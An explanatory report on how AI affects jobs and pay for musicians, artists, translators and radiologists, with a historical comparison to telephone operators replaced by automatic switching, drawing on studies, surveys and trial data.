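Much of the listening to AI tracks is fake, because fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the rate was still 85% in 2026, human listening to AI tracks made up less than half a per cent of all streams.

AI tracks can reduce musicians' pay without attracting many fans. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other companies use a pro rata model, in which artists' pay depends on their share of all streams. Suppose a service pays out $1 million a month for 100 million streams, or one cent each. If AI tracks add 10 million streams but bring in no new subscribers, the same $1 million is split across 110 million streams, and the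 human musicians get about $909,000. They lose 9% on average, and the loss affects even musicians whose fans never play an AI track.

The loss should be far smaller on Deezer, because the company removes fraudulent streams before it divides the money. Deezer calls the effect on artists minimal, but it sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to advertise how well the software works. Services that detect less fraud could be paying much more for AI tracks.

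Streaming figures also leave out commissions. A business that once hired a composer for an advertisement or a training video can now generate the music itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether composers are losing work this way, but the fall in freelance writing and design jobs suggests they are.

The best-known forecast of musicians' losses comes from a study that CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned with the consultancy PMP Strategy. Deezer also took part. The study puts nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, "at risk" by 2028. The societies want AI companies to pay their members, so a large figure helps their case. Revenue at risk may also never be lost, just as jobs exposed to AI may not disappear.

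### What buyers pay for a human maker

Psychologists test for a human premium, the extra people pay for human work, by showing people the same work under different labels. Any difference in their reactions then comes from what they believe about its maker. *Humans versus AI* describes a test with two abstract paintings, both by people. The researchers chose one at random to label as AI-made, and participants tended to prefer the other.

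*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments. People liked paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made, and rated them as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. The label had similar effects on music and on trust in news headlines. People marked work down even when they said they could not tell it from human work. Researchers usually explain this by saying that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to someone with experiences of their own. Consistent with this, participants in one study were less prejudiced against AI art after watching videos of robots physically making it.

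The effect on ratings is well established, but the size of its effect on spending is not. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, but people often say they will pay for things that they later don't buy. The stock-image site is a better test of spending because its customers used real money and could see the AI labels. They bought plenty of AI images at the same price as human-made ones. But they were mostly businesses that needed pictures for practical purposes, such as illustrating an article on petrol prices. Someone choosing a painting for a bedroom may care more about whether a person made it.

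The premium also depends on knowing who made the work. Participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and on average they liked the AI images more. People also tend to assume that a person made any unlabeled work. Before the experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, researchers showed people the 28 images without labels, and people thought most of them were human-made. According to the full title of *Beauty Is Human*, people who love AI-generated art "think a human made it".

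Buyers still prefer human work when they can't tell it from AI work, but human artists may no longer profit from that preference. An AI picture that passes as human-made can sell for the same premium, and a buyer who suspects this has less reason to pay extra for any picture. This is already possible in self-published fiction, since none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied came with a statement of whether they contained AI text. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis (2026) argues that if audiences value human work, reliable proof of where a work came from becomes economically important.

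Listeners need the same help, because many evidently don't know when they are playing AI-generated music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Deezer (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one. The survey respondents and the new users are different groups, though, and one track in a large library is not much.

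People object to some uses of AI more than others, so AI labels would not divide the market neatly. In the 2026 survey, 54% considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track using AI with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. A singer may therefore keep an audience while the sound engineer loses work. Only 41% of people who stream music wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks.

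### Chess and the few it pays

Chess shows that a human premium can last. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People still watch human players, and sponsors still pay them. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Programs play one another at a much higher standard, but their matches attract far fewer spectators.

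Chess spectators come to see two people compete under pressure, so better moves from a machine are no substitute. Tournament organisers ban computer help and check players for hidden devices, so fans don't have to judge from the moves whether a person chose them. Concert audiences can similarly see who is singing, but a stock photograph or the music in a training video doesn't show who made it.

Chess pays very few people, however. Only about 2,000 players have ever become grandmasters, and probably no more than a few dozen live well on prize money. Most of the others teach, write, comment on games or have another job. This was already true before computers could beat the best players, but it makes the survival of professional chess little comfort to the average illustrator. If art came to depend on the same kind of audience, famous novelists and bands could do as well as ever while most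 people who now live on commissions had to find other work.

Payments for training data are unlikely to replace that income. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies of books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The money comes to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, before legal fees, and many authors have to share it with their publishers. It is a one-time payment, however many books the models go on to write. Ireland has tried steadier support by paying some artists a weekly income, which a later section covers.

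## Translators

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most skilled workers have. Google Translate launched in 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT, so translators' experience shows the gradual effects of automation as well as the immediate ones. In the United States, the number of translators kept growing for years, though more slowly than before, and began to fall only recently. Their pay and the content of their work have suffered more than the number of jobs.

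### Seventy years of machine translation

Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, traces automatic translation to 1954, the year of the first significant attempt, on an IBM 701 computer. Governments hoped to use such machines to read Russian scientific papers. In 1966 the ALPAC report questioned whether the idea was feasible, and research funding shrank. Most people first encountered the technology in 1997, when the website Babel Fish offered free translation.

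The first version of Google Translate was a statistical system that used huge collections of already translated text to work out which words and phrases usually correspond. Translators had prepared much of this kind of material themselves in translation memories, databases that store each sentence next to its translation for reuse. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that these productivity tools also put translators' decisions into a form that machines could learn from.

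In late 2016 Google began switching its translation service to neural networks, which process a whole sentence instead of assembling it from phrases, and its translations became much more fluent. The large language models that followed from 2022 can also consider a whole document and follow instructions about tone. According to VoxBooster, by 2025 a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked first across 30 language pairs in WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems.

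Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month in nearly 250 languages (Colliander, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, 2026). The remaining errors are mostly factual and cultural rather than grammatical, and are more common in languages with less training data, according to Olga Beregovaya of the translation company Smartling (Chain of Thought, *Does AI replace human translators?*, 2026). Readers used to be able to suspect a mistranslation from its clumsy wording, but finding a mistake in fluent text takes someone who can read the original.

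### The jobs that never appeared

The best-known study of how machine translation affected employment is *Lost in translation*, by Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025). They divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and used Google searches to measure how much people in each one used Google Translate. They then compared the growth in jobs for translators and interpreters across these markets after 2010, when Google released the mobile app.

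A simple comparison of places could mislead because they differ in many ways. A city with many immigrants, for example, might use Google Translate more and also hire more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the software but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

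Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of the research, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less growth for each 1% increase in use. Frey and Llanos-Paredes calculate that without machine translation, about 28,000 more jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023. The United States had about 78,300 translators and interpreters in 2023, so the occupation would have been over a third larger.

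Demand for language skills also weakened in other occupations. In areas that used machine translation heavily, job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German grew more slowly, though Frey reports smaller effects in IT and engineering. This loss does not appear in counts of translators because it affects people such as bilingual customer-service staff, whose second language used to help them get hired.

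In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes presents objections to the study from Gabriel Fairman, who founded a company that sells translation software. Fairman argues that people who search for Google Translate are mostly consumers reading web pages, while companies buy most professional translation through long-term contracts. He adds that agencies seldom advertise and use freelancers they already know, and that jobs missing from the United States may have moved abroad.

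The point about advertisements matters for the results on language skills, but much less for the main result, which uses employment data. Searches are a crude measure of what companies do, but crude measures usually make a real effect look smaller. They would create a false one only if searches rose in places where translators were losing work for some other reason. If companies moved some of the work abroad, American translators would still have lost it, but not all of the 28,000 jobs would have been lost to machines.

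Frey and Llanos-Paredes's national total of 28,000 also depends on an assumption about places that used the software less, because comparing places shows only how much worse translators did where people used it more. And because translators work remotely, the person who loses work when a Chicago company stops buying translations may live in Ohio. The study makes a good case that machine translation slowed job growth, but the national total is much less certain.

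Google introduced its neural translation system for different languages at different times, which allows a separate test that doesn't depend on searches or on where translators live. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* compares language pairs on a large online marketplace before and after the change, and finds that people sold fewer translations afterward. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the fall at 13% to 20% for non-literary texts. Later studies found further losses for translators on freelance sites after ChatGPT's release, and losses for writers and illustrators too.

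*Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Marques (2023) reports in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that they varied little. But vacancy counts don't include freelance commissions, which a client can stop sending without dismissing anyone.

### Post-editing and the price of a word

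In post-editing, a machine produces the translation and a person corrects it. Most professional translators now do at least some post-editing. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites European surveys in which the share of translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30% in 2023 to over 50% in 2025.

Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to go faster. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, says one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. Another translator reported that agencies cut rates per word by about half. These cuts may be larger than usual. In a 2025 survey of freelancers by the agency GTS Translation, those who gave a discount for post-editing most often gave 10% to 30%, although some gave 50%.

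A lower rate per word need not mean lower pay per hour. A translator who handles 400 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $40 an hour. Earning the same at 7 cents a word takes about 570 words an hour, and at 5 cents, 800. Lower rates could still work out well for translators in 2023. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that post-edited translations cost clients about 40% less, so clients had more documents translated, and that translators got through more words an hour.

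Translators lose out when correcting a machine translation takes longer than the agency assumes. A careful post-editor has to read both the original and the machine's version. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the Financial Times that this was two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. A post-editor who works quickly and misses errors can earn more per hour than one who finds them, at least until the client notices the errors.

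Post-editing also changes who can do the job. The machine takes over choosing how to express a meaning, which many translators consider the most skilled and enjoyable part. Some experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and the Financial Times reports that less skilled people are replacing them. That extra competition tends to lower pay, as Gans argued happens when a job loses its hardest part. The opposite has happened to experienced programmers so far, because AI took over much of their routine typing and left them the design decisions.

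Some translators have moved into better work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that employment in language technology looks healthy, with more roles for linguists who can tell when a machine translation is good enough to use. But a company needs far fewer people to choose and test its translation system than it once needed to translate its documents.

### What translators report, and which ones answer

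Professional associations have surveyed their members about AI, but few members reply. In late 2025, for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's association to take a survey. Only 499 started it and 175 finished. Respondents commonly reported losing work and moving from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it, 52.8% were not and the rest were undecided.

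Almost four-fifths of respondents had more than ten years' experience, and just over half were freelancers. Freelancers may be more exposed than employees, because a company can cut outside work first, and worried people have more reason to spend 45 minutes on a survey about AI. Both effects would make the results too gloomy. But people who have already given up translating have usually left the association too, so the survey misses the worst outcomes. Respondents also varied in their views of AI, with 44% having mixed feelings and over a quarter feeling positive.

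A British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite found that post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. Those who did more of it thought their pay was less fair and felt less suited to their jobs. Two-thirds of British respondents still expected to stay in the profession for at least five years.

These surveys include few beginners. Only four of the Quebec respondents had two years' experience or less. Beginners used to learn on simple texts, which clients now give to machines. They also need supervision, but of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, 23 had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI.

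Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), based on interviews with four Chinese translators, describes the same trap. Clients want translators with years of experience, but the cheap jobs that once provided that experience pay as little as 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters. Ordinary work pays 150 to 200 yuan. High-end work paid 350 to 500 in 2017, so comparing the two rates exaggerates the fall. The pandemic and the departure of foreign companies also reduced demand.

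### How headcounts held up

When translation gets cheaper, translators can all keep their jobs but earn less. Suppose post-editing doubles the number of words a translator handles in an hour and halves the price per word. If clients order twice as many words, translators work the same hours for the same pay. If clients order only 50% more, there is only enough work to fill three-quarters of those hours. If that work is spread evenly, each translator earns a quarter less, but the official count of employed translators would not change.

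AI is likely to reduce translators' income more than their number, because freelancers and part-timers can lose half their commissions and still call themselves translators. This seems to have happened in China. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026) reports that the number of translation workers, about 6.87 million, was growing by 0.9% a year, although the industry's output fell in 2025. The output figures exclude technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the lost revenue probably went to them.

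American job figures combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, so new interpreting jobs can hide a loss of translation jobs. The country had 68,200 of these jobs in 2016, and the government expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, a trade publication. The number reached about 78,300 in 2023 but fell to 75,300 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025.

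Freelancers account for nearly all of the recent fall. The self-employed share fell from 32% in 2023 to 28% in 2025, so the number of self-employed translators fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at roughly 53,000. These are estimates, and the Bureau revises its methods, so small changes may mean little. Over a longer period, employees have declined too, as a share of all US employment. The Financial Times, whose data exclude freelancers, finds that translators' share is almost 20% below its peak.

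Pay has fallen behind as well. The median employed translator or interpreter earned $46,120 in 2016, 25% more than the median for all workers. In May 2025 the median was $60,170, a lead of 18%. These figures exclude the self-employed, who do much of the post-editing, so they probably understate how far pay has fallen behind. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that wages had dipped earlier, after Google Translate appeared, then recovered as translators moved to harder texts. Translators have less room to do that now that machines can handle many of the harder texts too.

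The Bureau expects employment to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, partly because it thinks computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. That claim is doubtful for common languages, and clients may accept translations that are not as good as a human's anyway. In China, companies already deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks without human work. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, a major employer, plans to cut its staff by 25% by 2030.

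Machine translation was cheap and widely used long before it clearly reduced the number of translators. Growth in that number slowed from about 2010, when the software was still poor, and the official American count began to fall after 2023, when the software was good. In 2020, headcounts alone did not show most of what was happening.

### Courts, hospitals, books and small languages

Court interpreters have the firmest protection. Most American states require them to be certified, so better software won't replace them unless the rules change. This protection doesn't extend to everyone who translates legal documents. The translator who told the Financial Times that agencies had halved their rates works partly on legal texts.

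Medical translation uses people because mistakes can hurt patients. That reason still holds in 2026, especially since fluent errors are hard to spot and someone has to answer for them. (The next section covers how legal liability slows automation.) But it justifies paying someone to check a translation, not necessarily to write it. Live interpreting is safer from automation because an interpreter has to keep confidences and deal with misunderstandings on the spot. Anna, who runs a medical translation company in China, told Huxiu that a day of high-end interpreting now earns up to 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

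Publishers still want human translators for books. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, told an audience in June that no reputable publisher would print a machine's translation directly. Peng has an interest in demand for translators, and a publisher could keep this rule while paying someone a low rate to edit the machine's draft. Creative difficulty alone does little to protect translators, since subtitles are full of jokes and slang and Čermoch's rate still fell by 70%. Literary translators may be safer if readers care who translated a novel, as some care who wrote it.

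Small languages remain difficult for machines to translate because there is less text to train on. Google covers 250 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak. This difficulty protects few translators' incomes, because most small languages have little paid translation work. The protection also may not last, because AI companies are trying to overcome the shortage of data.

Interpreters, who helped to keep the official count up, now face competition from machines too. In 2025 Google released a phone that translates calls between English and ten other languages in an imitation of the speaker's voice, and Apple added live translation to its earphones, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Huxiu reports that Chinese interpreters have already lost small and medium-sized events to automatic subtitles, and that their orders have fallen by at least 20%. Sign language interpreters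 have better prospects for now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for them to grow as more deaf people make video calls through an interpreter.

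## Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2026 American hospitals offer more training posts in radiology than ever, and Britain has a shortage of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon interpret medical images better than people. The work once looked easy to automate because the images are digital and the questions are often narrow, such as whether a lung contains a tumour.

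### Hinton's forecast

Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year period ended in late 2026. Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed.

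Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do, and gave advice that assumed it would replace radiologists. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. But the narrower prediction doesn't support his advice, because if hospitals need radiologists for anything besides image analysis, they have to keep training some, however well AI reads scans.

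### Jobs and pay since 2016

American hospitals offered a record 1,478 training posts in radiology in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026). The total was 1,412 a year earlier. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* lists 1,241 of the 2026 posts as diagnostic, up from 1,210. The other 237, up from 202, are in interventional radiology, where doctors use live images to guide needles and tubes through the body. More than half of the extra posts were therefore in the branch that depends least on reading scans.

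APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reports that the number of applicants for diagnostic posts has fallen by 15.5% since 2023. Fear of AI may have put some students off, but there are still many more applicants than posts.

Pay has also risen. In the 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa puts average income that year at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so most of the increase only kept up with inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts average income in 2025 at $571,000. Mousa also reports record vacancy rates. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has 400 radiologists in Rochester, Minnesota, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

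Every radiology department in Britain answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College estimates that the country is short of 2,313 full-time consultants (fully trained specialists), or 32% of the number it needs. The College, which represents radiologists, bases this figure on its view of what safe care requires, not on the number of jobs hospitals are trying to fill. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share of the year before, so newly qualified radiologists may struggle to find posts despite the shortage. The College blames tight budgets rather than AI.

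The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 1,094 for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These numbers are a poor measure of how much the tools help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals and found only three devices that researchers had tested on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

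### Tools that answered one question

Most of the models Mousa describes detect a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. A radiologist would need to run dozens of them to cover part of a day's work, and then combine the results. About 60% of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Developers neglected areas such as the spine and the thyroid, partly because they lacked enough labelled images to train on.

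Models also became less accurate in unfamiliar hospitals, by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently, and developers tend to train on clear images with a definite diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Yet among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A careful buyer therefore has to test a tool again before relying on it, which adds to the cost.

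A tool that does well in trials may not help in practice. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

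A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same images without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for tumours that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Medicare stopped paying extra for using the software in 2018. By then, nearly all American clinics had adopted it, but they did not need fewer radiologists.

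### The Swedish mammography trial

Newer software has done much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

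*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The last row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, gives interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
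| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per thousand women, with no significant increase in false alarms. The university emphasised the 12% fall in interval cancers, but chance could easily explain it. For interval cancers, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) shows only that AI screening was not substantially worse.

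Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could help distinguish between these two groups.

The 44% refers to readings rather than hours, and mammograms are only part of what radiologists read. The method also saves work only where two people read each image, and American clinics normally use one reader. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, does not think the results support replacing staff, since at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. But the AI did replace most second readings. Many Swedish regions have started using it, and because breast radiologists are scarce there,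 the time saved can go to other patients.

Screening may not need the first reader either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists. Hinton's prediction about image analysis was therefore close to right for screening mammograms. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that Britain has begun a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader.

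### The rest of the job

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking whether a patient needed a different scan. If AI made interpretation instant and the other work stayed the same, each radiologist could handle at most 56% more patients (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

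A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. These radiologists are much less protected than the average radiologist. A hospital could send fewer scans to outside radiologists without dismissing anyone, while keeping its own radiologists for consultations and procedures.

So far AI has saved little time even on reading scans. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it, but only one in five told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for finding abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which marks are false alarms.

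### More scans to read

Radiology became much faster once before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Patients don't usually pay the full price of a scan, so the important saving was in time. The median wait for an X-ray report after a visit to an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors began ordering scans whose results would once have come too late to help.

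Scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading explains only part of this growth. It explains even less of the recent growth in Britain, where AI has hardly made reading faster. The Royal College attributes that growth to an ageing population and to clinical guidelines that call for more imaging. Over the past five years, demand for complex scans grew by about 33% (5.9% a year) and the number of radiologists by about 21% (3.9% a year), so each radiologist would have had to handle 10% more scans to keep up. AI could therefore have raised productivity by 10% over those years without making any radiologists unnecessary.

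This protection depends on health services continuing to pay for more scans. The College itself thinks doctors order too many scans that don't help the patient.

### Regulators and insurers

The FDA requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool usually has to show only that it performs as well as a product already on the market, because a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools to pass, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the condition, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

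Hospitals also need insurance. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Many contracts now cover a diagnosis only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it. The maker of IDx-DR gets around this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they follow the instructions. Other companies could do the same if they trusted their products enough, so the obstacle is financial as well as legal.

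Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said in March 2026 that its hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulation allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists* reports that Katz saw a chance to save money. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Katz employs radiologists and Brunner is one, so neither is a neutral judge of what AI can do. But Katz's remark shows that at least one large employer would like to hire fewer radiologists.

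Europe has allowed a limited form of autonomous reading since 2022, when ChestLink won clearance there. The program, described in The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, reports on chest X-rays that look entirely normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. A rule like this removes the easiest readings first, so it could reduce radiologists' work well before AI can handle difficult cases.

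### What general models changed in 2026

AI systems were limited to single findings by the technology, and that limit is disappearing. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that examine a whole chest X-ray and draft the report (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Another company, Harrison.ai, announced the same status for its report-writing software in November. The status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale, and a radiologist still has to check the drafts. The status also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate in a new hospital. That problem is technological too, but hospitals can only find out whether developers have solved it by testing the models on their own patients.

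Early gains in speed are modest. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that a similar system from the company Cognita made reading chest X-rays 18% more efficient in preliminary tests. If radiologists gained as much on every kind of scan and spent 36% of their time reading scans, they would save about two hours in a 40-hour week. British demand for complex scans grew by 9% in the latest year alone, which would more than use up that time. Better models could save much more time, especially if they also took over some paperwork.

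The requirement for a doctor is institutional, so better models alone won't remove it. In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale. In August it asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI, so the rules may change. Even if the law let AI sign every report, hospitals would still need someone to do consultations and procedures.

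AI became capable of reading screening mammograms in the early 2020s, and about half of American radiologists were using some AI by 2024. Training posts, pay and vacancies show no displacement yet. Hospitals have to plan well ahead, because a radiologist takes about five years to train after medical school. If they had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would have had almost no newly qualified ones from about 2021, while the number of scans kept rising. Prospects are harder to forecast for someone who starts training in 2026, because that career could last into the 2060s.

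## Telephone operators and human computers

Radiologists have kept their jobs, so two older occupations are better evidence of how long machines take to replace workers entirely. Telephone operators connected calls by hand, and human computers did calculations for scientists, engineers and governments. A telephone company could replace most of a town's operators overnight, but AT&T, the largest American telephone company, took nearly 60 years to do it everywhere. Electronic machines replaced human computers in about 20 years.

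### One city at a time

Telephone lines ended at a switchboard, where an operator asked callers whom they wanted to reach and plugged a wire into the right socket. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven women of that generation did the job at some point.

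Mechanical switches let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used AT&T records and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when each city adopted them. They focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, because cities of that size usually converted all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had converted. Feigenbaum and Gross then used census records to compare young women's jobs before and after the change, with cities that still had manual switchboards as a control group.

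Larger cities tended to switch to dial service first, so the comparison adjusts for population. Chance also affected the timing. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

A company needed two or three years to prepare, but engineers made the change in minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboard and connecting the machine. The number of young women working as operators then fell by 50% to 80%, and the drop was visible within two years. Companies kept some operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

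The national figures moved much more slowly:

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Share who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 68.5% | 59.2% | 27.8% |
| Share of AT&T's telephones with automatic switching | almost none | 32% | 60% |

The number of operators grew by 35% in the 1920s, even as machines took over a third of AT&T's telephones, because people were making more calls. In the 1930s the number of operators fell by only 16%, but the number of young women in the job fell by about 60%, while the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose by almost half. Part of the shift happened because teenagers were staying at school longer. Still, work for beginners collapsed in a way that total employment didn't show, as has recently happened with software developers.

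### Operators ten years later

Individual operators are difficult to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors, to link records despite these name changes. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

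Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not. The figure is small because most women left the job within ten years anyway. About a third of those who would otherwise have stayed had left. The effects were largest for operators over 25, who were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

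Women who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, their occupations paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities without dials. The census didn't ask about wages until 1940, so these figures use each occupation's typical pay in that year and miss any pay cuts within an occupation.

In a US government survey from the time, 18 of 78 operators who had lost their jobs a year earlier were working for the telephone company again, and 33 had found work in other industries. About a third were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

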